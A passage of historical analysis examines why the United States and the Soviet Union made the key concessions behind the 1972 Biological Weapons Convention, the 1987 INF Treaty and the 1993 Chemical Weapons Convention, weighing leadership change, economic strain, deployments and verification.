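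Moscow made the decisive concession on 30 March 1971, when it presented a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. This was a surprise, because a news headline on 20 February had reported that the Soviets were still pressing for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons. The new text was close to the British one. Kissinger (1971), in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, told Nixon that the main difference was that the Soviet draft had no article forbidding use. He thought such an article unnecessary if nobody could possess the weapons. As with the test ban, Moscow had accepted roughly what it had earlier refused, so better terms explain little of the change.

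The best clue to Moscow's reasons is *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a memorandum that Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff wrote the same day. Guhin recalled that the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted that Moscow could move once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. He inferred that the Soviets now expected ratification fairly soon. This was an American interpretation, but it was based on what Roshchin had said before the concession. If Guhin was right, Nixon's 1969 decision helped persuade Moscow, because it included a promise to seek ratification. Moscow then waited almost four years for ratification, while senators argued about whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

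The concession also came after the Politburo had accepted Kissinger's missile offer in principle and before the SALT announcement of May 1971. Brezhnev may have wanted several agreements at once to improve relations with Washington, which would explain the timing, although no known Soviet record confirms this.

According to the U.S. State Department's history of the convention, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the UN General Assembly commended the treaty that December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China took no part in the negotiations and called the treaty a "sham". The U.S. Senate approved both the convention and the Geneva Protocol in December 1974, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

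### Crisis, parity, money and a new president

No near-disaster with biological weapons preceded any of these decisions. The accidents with nerve gas embarrassed the American government, but nothing in the review suggests that they made officials fear a biological war.

No one calculated parity either. American officials knew too little about Soviet biological weapons to compare the two sides, and the review called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". It recommended giving up the ability to retaliate with biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union had. This was easier because the United States could deter a major attack with nuclear weapons, and could have done so even if the two nuclear arsenals had been unequal.

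Giving up biological weapons saved little money. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease that decayed in storage, cost $800,000 a year. None of the summary's arguments for or against keeping the weapons concerns money.

Exhaustion is a somewhat better explanation. Wampler writes that the Vietnam War fuelled criticism of the biological programme, and the administration felt an urgent need to respond. But Nixon's secret order exempted tear gas and herbicides, which the United States was using in Vietnam, and he kept the stock of lethal chemical weapons.

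The change of president mattered more. No administration had reviewed the subject for over 15 years, and Laird asked for a study after three months in office. Nixon also wanted the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. But Britain had proposed a separate ban before Nixon's election, and scientists were pressing for one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, sent him papers on the weapons' risks and limited value. A different new president might have listened to the same advice. A change of leader also cannot explain the decisive concession, Moscow's acceptance of a separate treaty, because Brezhnev was in power both when Moscow rejected the idea and when it agreed.

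The low value of the weapons is the best explanation on the Western side. This explanation meets both tests that would support the sceptics, because officials rated the weapons poorly before serious bargaining began and one side gave them up before being offered anything. No comparable evidence shows that Soviet leaders thought the same, and what they did next suggests they did not.

### No inspectors, and a large secret programme

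The test ban and SALT limited things that each superpower could observe from outside the other's territory. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, even from the inside. The convention bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a flask of bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Mulley told Parliament that no inspection beforehand could guarantee that a country was not making the weapons.

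A diplomat at the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations (1967) agreed that germ weapons ought to be easier to ban than others, but thought the dispute over inspection would prevent a treaty. He feared that the Soviet Union would never accept adequate inspection and that the United States would accept nothing less. By 1971 the United States had stopped asking for it. Kissinger explained that effective inspections would be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that since the weapons had "questionable utility", every agency considered a complaints procedure good enough. The Americans placed so little value on the weapons that they did not think they would lose much if someone cheated, which made a treaty possible without solving the problem of verification.

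Wright suspects that Britain and the United States also wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. The unsigned comment rejects this and says that officials simply thought a ban could not be verified. According to the comment, Britain pressed to the end for a way to investigate alleged attacks, but the United States stopped supporting the idea after the Soviet concession. Under the final text, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

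The Soviet Union violated the convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose laboratories and factories developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation but never took the matter to the Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme, not the convention's own procedures. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

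Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The permission for some offensive research looked suspicious, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have helped sustain it, but they came too late to explain why the Soviet government created Biopreparat.

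### Whether the convention counts as a success

The convention succeeded in the limited sense that states signed it and it entered into force, but it had much less effect on the weapons themselves. The United States would have destroyed its stocks anyway, Britain had already stated that it had none, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the treaty. An attempt to add verification failed in 2001.

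In 1971, however, Moscow would have refused inspectors, and Washington did not want them in its own laboratories either, so the likely alternative to a convention without inspections was no convention at all. Any later president could then have reversed Nixon's policy. The convention made that policy a permanent obligation and gave countries without biological weapons a formal reason not to start, though it is impossible to know how many would otherwise have acquired them. Its members also promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

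The convention is poor evidence of what persuades rivals to give up weapons they value, because the Americans had already renounced their biological weapons and the Soviets secretly kept theirs. Both governments also kept their chemical weapons, and a treaty banning those came only in 1993.

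## The INF Treaty of 1987: new leadership, Soviet economic strain and NATO's missiles

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were new and the armed forces wanted them, unlike the biological weapons that Nixon renounced. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's bases, which Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963. The Soviet Union had rejected a very similar deal in 1981. By 1987 it had a new leader and a weaker economy, NATO had put new missiles into Western Europe, and the superpowers had been through a war scare.

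### The quarrel over missiles in Europe

SALT limited missiles that could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, but not shorter-range ones. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit any city in Western Europe from Soviet territory, but only parts of Alaska in the United States. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that a few party secretaries and the defence minister made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

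NATO's strategy of flexible response required it to be able to answer an attack at a similar level, but it had no missile comparable to the SS-20. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, worried that this gap would weaken the American promise to defend Europe. A president might hesitate to fire long-range missiles at the Soviet Union if the Soviets would retaliate against American cities. In December 1979 NATO made its two-track decision to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, argue that the decision was at least as much about the credibility of the alliance as about the Soviet threat.

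On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5. Under this proposal, known as the zero option, Moscow would have scrapped missiles it already had in return for the cancellation of missiles NATO had not yet deployed. Many of the officials who drafted it expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the compromise.

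The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It soon abandoned the talks on long-range weapons too. Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, wrote that the prospects for arms control looked bleaker than at any time since the test ban treaty.

### From stalemate to a separate treaty

In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to start talks again, this time tying INF to long-range weapons and missile defence. Soviet leaders worried most about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had announced in March 1983 in the hope of shielding the United States from missiles. They feared it would let the Americans strike first, or strike from space.

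Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, beginning with a 50% cut in long-range forces and the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe. At a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, he agreed to exclude British and French nuclear forces from the deal and accepted zero medium-range missiles in Europe. He and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Since the Soviet side treated all its offers as one package, the understanding on European missiles collapsed with the rest.

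Gorbachev made the decisive concession on 28 February 1987, when he announced that he would sign an INF agreement separately. He had raised the idea of a separate deal in late 1985, but at that point he still wanted to include the British and French forces. Washington had never made signing depend on limits to SDI, so his 1987 announcement removed the main obstacle.

The remaining disputes took nine months to settle, and Moscow gave way on most of them. In April George Shultz, the American secretary of state, pressed Gorbachev in Moscow to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka. Soviet engineers had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the range the treaty covered, but Gorbachev agreed. In June NATO endorsed a "double zero" on intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, despite the doubts of the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.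 In July Gorbachev extended the double zero to Soviet missiles in Asia. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to scrap his country's own Pershings, apparently after a private plea from Reagan.

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and the two countries had three years to destroy their missiles. Gassert and colleagues give the totals by type:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
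|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889: 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles | 677: 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957: 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 169 Pershing IA |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The inspection rules went far beyond anything in the earlier treaties. Each government declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors checked these figures and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years they could also visit the listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times towards the end. Each country kept a permanent team at the gates of a factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier than a ceiling would have, because they could prove a violation by finding a single banned missile, without an exact count.

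In the spring of 1987 Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting inspections at any time and place, and offered to go further than they wanted. The final text limited inspectors to the listed sites. By then the United States was also concerned about its own secrets. In February 1988, according to minutes that Vaynman quotes, Shultz told a meeting that the government would have to weigh "the intrusiveness of inspections we require" against the effect on American security. He was discussing the next treaty, on long-range weapons, but this was the same conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and this time it worried Washington more than Moscow.

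### The war scare of 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Two months later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger, although historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

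Reagan's thinking shifted that autumn. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack, and in January 1984 he gave a conspicuously friendly speech. It is harder to attribute the shift to the exercise itself, because the fullest account of the Soviet reaction came from a KGB officer spying for Britain and reached the White House only months later. Reagan was also already thinking about nuclear war in October, when he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and attended a briefing on American war plans.

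Beth Fischer made the best-known case that the war scare changed Reagan's policy in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), but she has since qualified it. Her later *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* presents Reagan's military build-up, SDI and disarmament proposals as consistent from his own point of view. The zero option supports this later reading, because Reagan proposed it two years before the scare and it remained the core of the American position on European missiles in 1987. The scare may have made him keener to meet a Soviet leader, but it did not reduce his demands.

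The treaty took another four years because the missing concession had to come from the Soviet Union. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader during the scare, was dying, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, held office for only 13 months. Savranskaya and Blanton think the scare made Moscow less flexible. Soviet staff officers had been concluding since the early 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe, but the tension up to the end of 1983 kept this view from spreading beyond the General Staff. Anatoly Dobrynin, who was still ambassador in Washington at the time, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" because Moscow prepared for a long confrontation.

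The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 is more likely to have frightened Moscow into moving. It happened ten months before the concession and showed Soviet leaders what radioactive fallout could do to their country. But Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the explosion, so it can only have strengthened a view he already held.

### What the arms race cost and what the treaty saved

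In the mid-1980s, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17% of its national output on defence, compared with about 6% in the United States. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the true share was 20% and that the military took 40% of the state budget. All these figures are rough, because much of the spending was secret and Soviet planners set prices that had little to do with costs.

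The burden had been heavy for decades, but the economy was becoming less able to carry it. Growth had slowed sharply since the early 1970s. Oil was the country's main source of hard currency, and according to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *The Father of Perestroika*, the price of a barrel fell from $35 in 1980 to less than $10 in 1986.

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the best-known economic account in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argue that Moscow had few attractive alternatives to retreat because of Soviet decline, the cost of the military and the empire, and growing isolation from the way Western companies organised production. In their view, Gorbachev's new ideas caught on largely because they suited these conditions, and even conservative officials and generals came to accept that the country had to cut back. Robert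 English replied in 2002 that decline could have led to several policies, and that Gorbachev and a circle of reform-minded advisers chose this one. Savranskaya and Blanton also stress the advisers, especially Alexander Yakovlev, Anatoly Chernyaev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

Gorbachev talked about the economy in private. He told a Politburo meeting on 8 October 1986 that the arms race was "overloading our economy" and called for concessions on medium-range missiles, according to an extract from Der Spiegel reprinted in National Review. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes Chernyaev's notes of Gorbachev's summing-up before the summit, in which he warned that if Moscow clung to its old positions, it would be drawn into a race "beyond our strength" and lose it. Japanese officers told Admiral Kato much the same in 1921.

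But he was trying to persuade colleagues, and the economy was a good argument to use. In an assessment made after Reykjavik, however, which the National Security Archive has published, Soviet officials rejected the American belief that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. They also had reason to deny weakness after a failed summit, so neither statement settles the matter.

The INF Treaty itself saved very little money. It covered only 3 to 4% of the superpowers' nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had already paid for its missiles and had to spend a good deal more to destroy the SS-23s. The treaty let both sides keep the warheads, and the Americans planned to reuse those from the Pershing II in bombs. To get a reduction large enough to matter to the budget, Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for a treaty.

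Economic strain could still have mattered if INF was a first step towards larger savings. Gorbachev wanted a treaty halving long-range forces before Reagan left office, and above all he wanted to avoid a new race in space. One of the Reykjavik background papers that Holloway published rated Soviet long-range forces on a par with American ones, but put Soviet research on space-based missile defence four to five years behind. If that was right, the Soviet Union had a strong reason to stop the competition early.

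The timing limits how much the oil price can explain. The General Staff had its programme for abolishing nuclear weapons basically ready by the summer of 1985, before the price collapsed. The concession of February 1987 came after the collapse, but the known arguments for it that month were about American politics and European opinion rather than money. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain the Soviet retreat as a whole rather than a single decision, and on that larger question their case is strong. It explains why a Soviet leader would want to end the arms race much better than why Gorbachev gave up his bargaining position on SDI when he did.

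### Why Gorbachev conceded in February 1987

The concession is unusually well documented. From 2 to 6 February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, that the package would block any further progress. On 25 February Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum urging him to break it up. According to a National Security Archive collection (2019), Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran and illegal aid to rebels in Nicaragua, had weakened Reagan, and that the right wing of Reagan's party was strong. He thought Moscow needed to offer something new if it wanted any agreement in Reagan's last two years in office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which he expected to look bad in Europe, and a bold offer would distract from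 that.

The Politburo agreed the next day. Gorbachev argued that nothing else would restart the talks, and Shevardnadze repeated the point about European opinion. Everyone present supported the decision, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov.

Surprisingly, Yakovlev did not discuss whether the Soviet Union could accept an unrestricted SDI. By then Gorbachev and his circle were much less afraid of it. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work, and others had told Gorbachev that cheap decoys and extra warheads could defeat it. In March 1986 Gorbachev had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI", but he took almost a year to do so himself.

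The evidence supports leadership change as an explanation for the treaty. The Soviet concession came after Gorbachev took power, and he repeatedly overruled officials who defended the old position. Before Reykjavik he rejected negotiating instructions written by Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats. He instead adopted most of Chernyaev's suggestions, including eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe without regard to British and French forces. In April 1987 he and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of a meeting with Shultz until they had given up the SS-23 and moved on to other subjects. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and did not mention the concession, which he announced to them in July.

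Sokolov called the decision on the SS-23 a "state crime". At the end of May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in the middle of Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov. The officers' complaint was somewhat overstated. Papers from October 1987 show that a modified SS-23 could fly 600 kilometres, which was within the range the treaty would ban, and that the people who wrote them wanted to hide this from the Americans.

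There is no evidence that Gorbachev's predecessors were about to concede. Chernenko's government had returned to the talks, but only on condition that they also covered space weapons. But the General Staff had drafted the 1986 abolition plan, which gives some support to Brooks and Wohlforth's claim that conservatives also wanted to cut back. The General Staff seems to have had mixed motives. It expected the Americans to refuse, and if they agreed, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in troops and tanks. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and, according to his spokesman, Andrei Grachev, used it to trap his generals into supporting deep cuts.

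A new leader was therefore probably necessary for this treaty at this time, but not sufficient. Gorbachev held power for almost two years before he made the concession. During that time he met Reagan twice, decided that the president really wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and failed to get agreement on his package. Economic strain may also have helped a reformer come to power and, if so, it partly caused what he did.

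### Whether NATO's missiles forced the result

Supporters of NATO's deployment believe that it compelled Moscow to accept the zero option. Comparing the two bargains shows what they have in mind.

| | Reagan's offer of 1981 | Treaty of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles | 572 planned, none deployed | 846 built |
| Soviet missiles | SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 | The same, plus a new cruise missile and all shorter-range missiles |
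| British and French forces | Not included | Not included |
| SDI | Not yet announced | Not limited |

Moscow gave up more in 1987 than Reagan had asked for in 1981, but it also got more in return, because the Pershing II, only planned in 1981, was now deployed in West Germany. The missile could reach Soviet targets in about 15 to 20 minutes by NATO's estimate, or 5 to 8 by Moscow's. American specialists denied that it had the range or accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack, but Moscow did not believe them. Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple" while preparing for Reykjavik, and used almost the same image in his memoirs. Savranskaya and Blanton say that the Soviet military, though angry over the SS-23, supported the treaty because it wanted to be rid of the Pershing IIs.

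This is strong evidence that NATO's deployment gave the United States something worth trading, much as Safeguard had in the SALT talks. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20, told the Politburo in October 1986 that doing so had been "a major error in our European policy". It had led to a new threat to Soviet territory, while the SS-20s still could not reach most of the United States.

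At first, however, the deployment stopped the talks. Andropov's government responded by moving more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Chernenko's government faced the Pershings for a year without offering to remove the SS-20s. Only Gorbachev, the third leader under the same pressure, made a deal, so the pressure cannot have forced the result by itself. Gorbachev might have given up the SS-20s even without the Pershings, but Reagan would have had much less to offer him in return, and the Soviet generals would have had less reason to agree.

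Parity explains the treaty less well. Morriss treats it as the necessary condition for Soviet agreements up to and including INF, but the Soviet Union was well ahead in the missiles the treaty covered and destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. If Morriss means parity in long-range forces, that had existed since the 1970s and did not prevent the refusal of 1981.

The sceptics' view that states ban only what they do not need partly fits the SS-20. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield even 50 would be impossible and most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Removing nuclear missiles from both sides would leave the Soviet Union with the larger army, which is why Thatcher and Kohl were uneasy about the treaty. But the studies were done before the SS-20 entered service,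 so they can't explain why Moscow gave it up in 1987.

### Trust and doubt

Gassert and colleagues regard trust between Reagan and Gorbachev as a key element in the treaty, but add that it would not have grown if it had not suited both sides. Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, also study the treaty as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability. Vaynman thinks American doubt about whether the Soviet Union would cheat mattered more. American officials had been confident that it would cheat if it could, but Gorbachev's arrival made them less sure. Vaynman argues that this gave both sides room to design a treaty with intrusive inspections. A deal was now worth the risk, provided that inspectors could catch the Soviets if they did cheat.

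In March 1987 the CIA sent Reagan a paper on Soviet policy. According to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989*, he wrote on it, "So let's take advantage of this eagerness to put something over on us." He evidently suspected a trick but wanted to negotiate anyway. When his advisers met him in Miami on 10 September, they were still arguing about how much inspection to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

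Vaynman sees similar doubt in Moscow. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers wrote about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in that year's elections. Vaynman admits that precise accounts are scarce, but infers that the advisers wondered whether a president under such pressure might now be serious about limits. Yakovlev's memorandum points to a slightly different conclusion, since he took Reagan's weakness as a reason to hurry and offer more before the chance of any agreement disappeared.

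Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that Reagan's troubles and the pressures on Gorbachev together created an opening for a deal that would let the president leave office with a success. Reagan's troubles cannot explain the American terms, which predated the scandal, but they may explain why he overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads.

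The Reykjavik talks support Vaynman against the view that the leaders simply came to trust each other. Reagan promised to share SDI technology once it worked, and Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept them. Four months later Moscow set aside the part of the bargain that required such trust and kept the part that inspectors could check.

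### The end of the treaty

The 13 years of inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 President Barack Obama's government publicly accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. It gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

Russian violations were the United States' stated reason for leaving the treaty in 2019, and its NATO allies backed the charge, some without much enthusiasm. China was another reason. The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, and in 1987 neither had seen Chinese missiles as an urgent problem. By 2019 both governments felt that the treaty restricted them while China built the missiles they had given up.

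## The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993: long preparation and the end of the Cold War

Moscow's new willingness in 1987 to admit inspectors also cleared the way for a ban on chemical weapons, though governments needed another five years to finish it. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use poison gas and other toxic chemicals as weapons, gives them ten years to destroy their stocks, and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The final text came after Iraq's gas attacks, the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War, but diplomats in Geneva had been working on a draft since the early 1980s, and much of it was ready before the last two of these events.

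### Why a chemical ban took two decades longer

When governments banned biological weapons separately in 1972, they had good reasons to expect more trouble with chemical ones. Armies had used gas and thought it worked. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations from a United Nations research institute, writes that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including some 100,000 deaths. The superpowers had since accumulated tens of thousands of tons of far deadlier agents. American and British officials argued that a chemical ban needed strict inspection because cheating on it, unlike cheating on a biological ban, might bring a large military advantage. Bernauer is somewhat sceptical of this argument, because the armed forces did not want to give up chemical weapons anyway.

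Inspectors would also have to visit civilian factories. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, a solvent found in ballpoint pen ink can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants. The INF Treaty, by comparison, put a permanent team at one factory in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

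In 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a treaty that left each state to check its own compliance, which most Western governments would not accept. In private talks between 1976 and 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a treaty should ban all chemical weapons and give states ten years to destroy them. They could not agree on compulsory inspections, and the talks stopped as relations worsened.

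### The rolling text and the Soviet turn

In March 1980 the disarmament committee in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, set up a working group on chemical weapons. The committee had 40 members and decided everything by consensus. From 1984 the negotiators kept a "rolling text", a non-binding draft treaty that they updated after each session. They put disputed wording in brackets and recorded individual governments' objections in footnotes. This let them settle how to supervise the destruction of a stockpile, for instance, while still arguing about where else inspectors could go.

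The convention's structure came from an American draft that George Bush, then vice president, presented on 18 April 1984. Its boldest article would have let a government demand an inspection "anytime, anywhere" on 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal for the other side. But these challenge inspections would have covered only military and other government sites, because the US Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. Washington later added companies that supplied the government, but Moscow wanted the article to cover every private plant. The conference adopted the draft's outline, although the Soviet Union had immediately dismissed the draft, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

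Soviet leaders dropped their objections in stages. In 1982 they accepted inspectors at the sites where states would destroy their weapons, and in February 1984 they agreed that inspectors could stay there permanently. They moved faster after Gorbachev came to power. In March 1987 Moscow admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them. On 6 August Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Britain had made this easier by suggesting that a challenged state could offer alternatives to full access, such as samples from around a building, but Moscow soon went further and accepted the American version. In October it showed its weapons to diplomats from 51 countries at the Shikhany military site.

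Bernauer attributes the change mainly to developments inside the Soviet bloc. New leadership therefore explains the Soviet side of this bargain about as well as it explains the INF Treaty, but it cannot explain why negotiators did not finish the convention until 1992.

### Halabja and the Paris conference

Iraq began using gas on a large scale against Iranian troops in 1984. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons that year and several times afterward, but the Security Council responded weakly until 1988. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq, which caused an international outcry. Iraq refused to let a United Nations team investigate.

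Halabja came seven months after Moscow accepted challenge inspections, so it cannot have caused that concession. Iraq's earlier attacks did not prompt the American proposals either, since Bush had presented Washington's requirements for a verifiable ban in February 1983. The attacks did get the attention of presidents and foreign ministers. Reagan called for an international conference, and in January 1989 149 states met in Paris and unanimously condemned the use of chemical weapons. The organisers had agreed beforehand not to single out Iraq for blame, to make sure that everyone came. Some Arab governments said in Paris that they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones.

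During 1989, governments in Geneva increased the number of working groups from three to five and tidied up the draft. But Bernauer, who finished writing that December without knowing how the talks would end, saw no significant progress there on any of the major political questions. This suggests that Halabja had not frightened governments into agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree between themselves on detailed procedures for challenge inspections, drawing on their experience with the INF Treaty.

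Halabja may have had some influence on France. In 1987 the French government proposed letting any member of the convention keep or build a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons during the ten-year destruction period. President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988, six months after the attack, but Bernauer attributes the withdrawal to objections from nearly every other delegation.

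### The last 2%

In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy 98% of the American stockpile within eight years of the convention taking effect if the Soviet Union joined and did the same. The United States would destroy the rest only if every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. It also reserved the right to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack.

Bush and Gorbachev included this condition in an accord they signed on 1 June 1990. Under the terms in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), both countries would stop production, start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, and have no more than 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. Eight years after the worldwide convention took effect, they would be down to 500 tons. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries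 had joined the convention to justify destroying the rest. That decision would need the consent of every state at the conference that had publicly declared its chemical weapons by the end of 1991 and had joined promptly. Washington and Moscow could therefore each have blocked it, so the two largest owners might have kept some chemical weapons while other governments gave them up for good.

Bush made the decisive concession on 13 May 1991, about ten weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the Gulf War. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991), he announced that the United States would give up the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", once the convention entered into force. It would also destroy its entire stock within ten years, without conditions. Adolph Ritter von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the final negotiations, thought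 that real urgency had developed only since 1991. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), he wrote that concessions made that summer had produced a complete ban with the same obligations for everyone.

The rules for challenge inspections took another year. Some delegations wanted to give a country only a few hours to prepare, others wanted six days, and someone suggested six months. Under the compromise, a government may have as little as 12 hours' notice of which site the inspectors want to see before they reach the country. It can normally take up to 48 hours to prepare, or 120 in exceptional cases, and it may hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons if it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters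 majority.

This was much weaker than "anytime, anywhere". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, keeping foreign spies out of military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem than protecting trade secrets, which American negotiators often spoke of. As in the INF talks, governments worried more about inspections once they expected to be inspected themselves.

The conference agreed on the text on 3 September 1992, and ADST reports that 130 states signed within two days after it opened for signature in Paris. The convention required 65 ratifications and entered into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. The organisation that carries out inspections now has 193 member states. Violations have still occurred. Wasil and colleagues note that members suspended some of Syria's rights after it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors.

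### What the Gulf War changed

The case that the Gulf War caused the concession is much stronger than the case for Halabja. The war came just before the concession, and Bush gave it as his reason. He had insisted for almost 20 months on keeping the last 2%, so a change of leader cannot explain the concession.

But this was a public statement, and Bush had an obvious reason to mention a popular victory. He also said only that the war had "renewed and reinforced" a conviction he already held, which is believable, since he had presented the draft of 1984. The war was also not a clear argument for disarmament. Saddam Hussein had threatened coalition troops with gas, which could equally have been a reason to keep some for retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* urged Bush to reverse the decision because it would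 leave the United States exposed to chemical attack.

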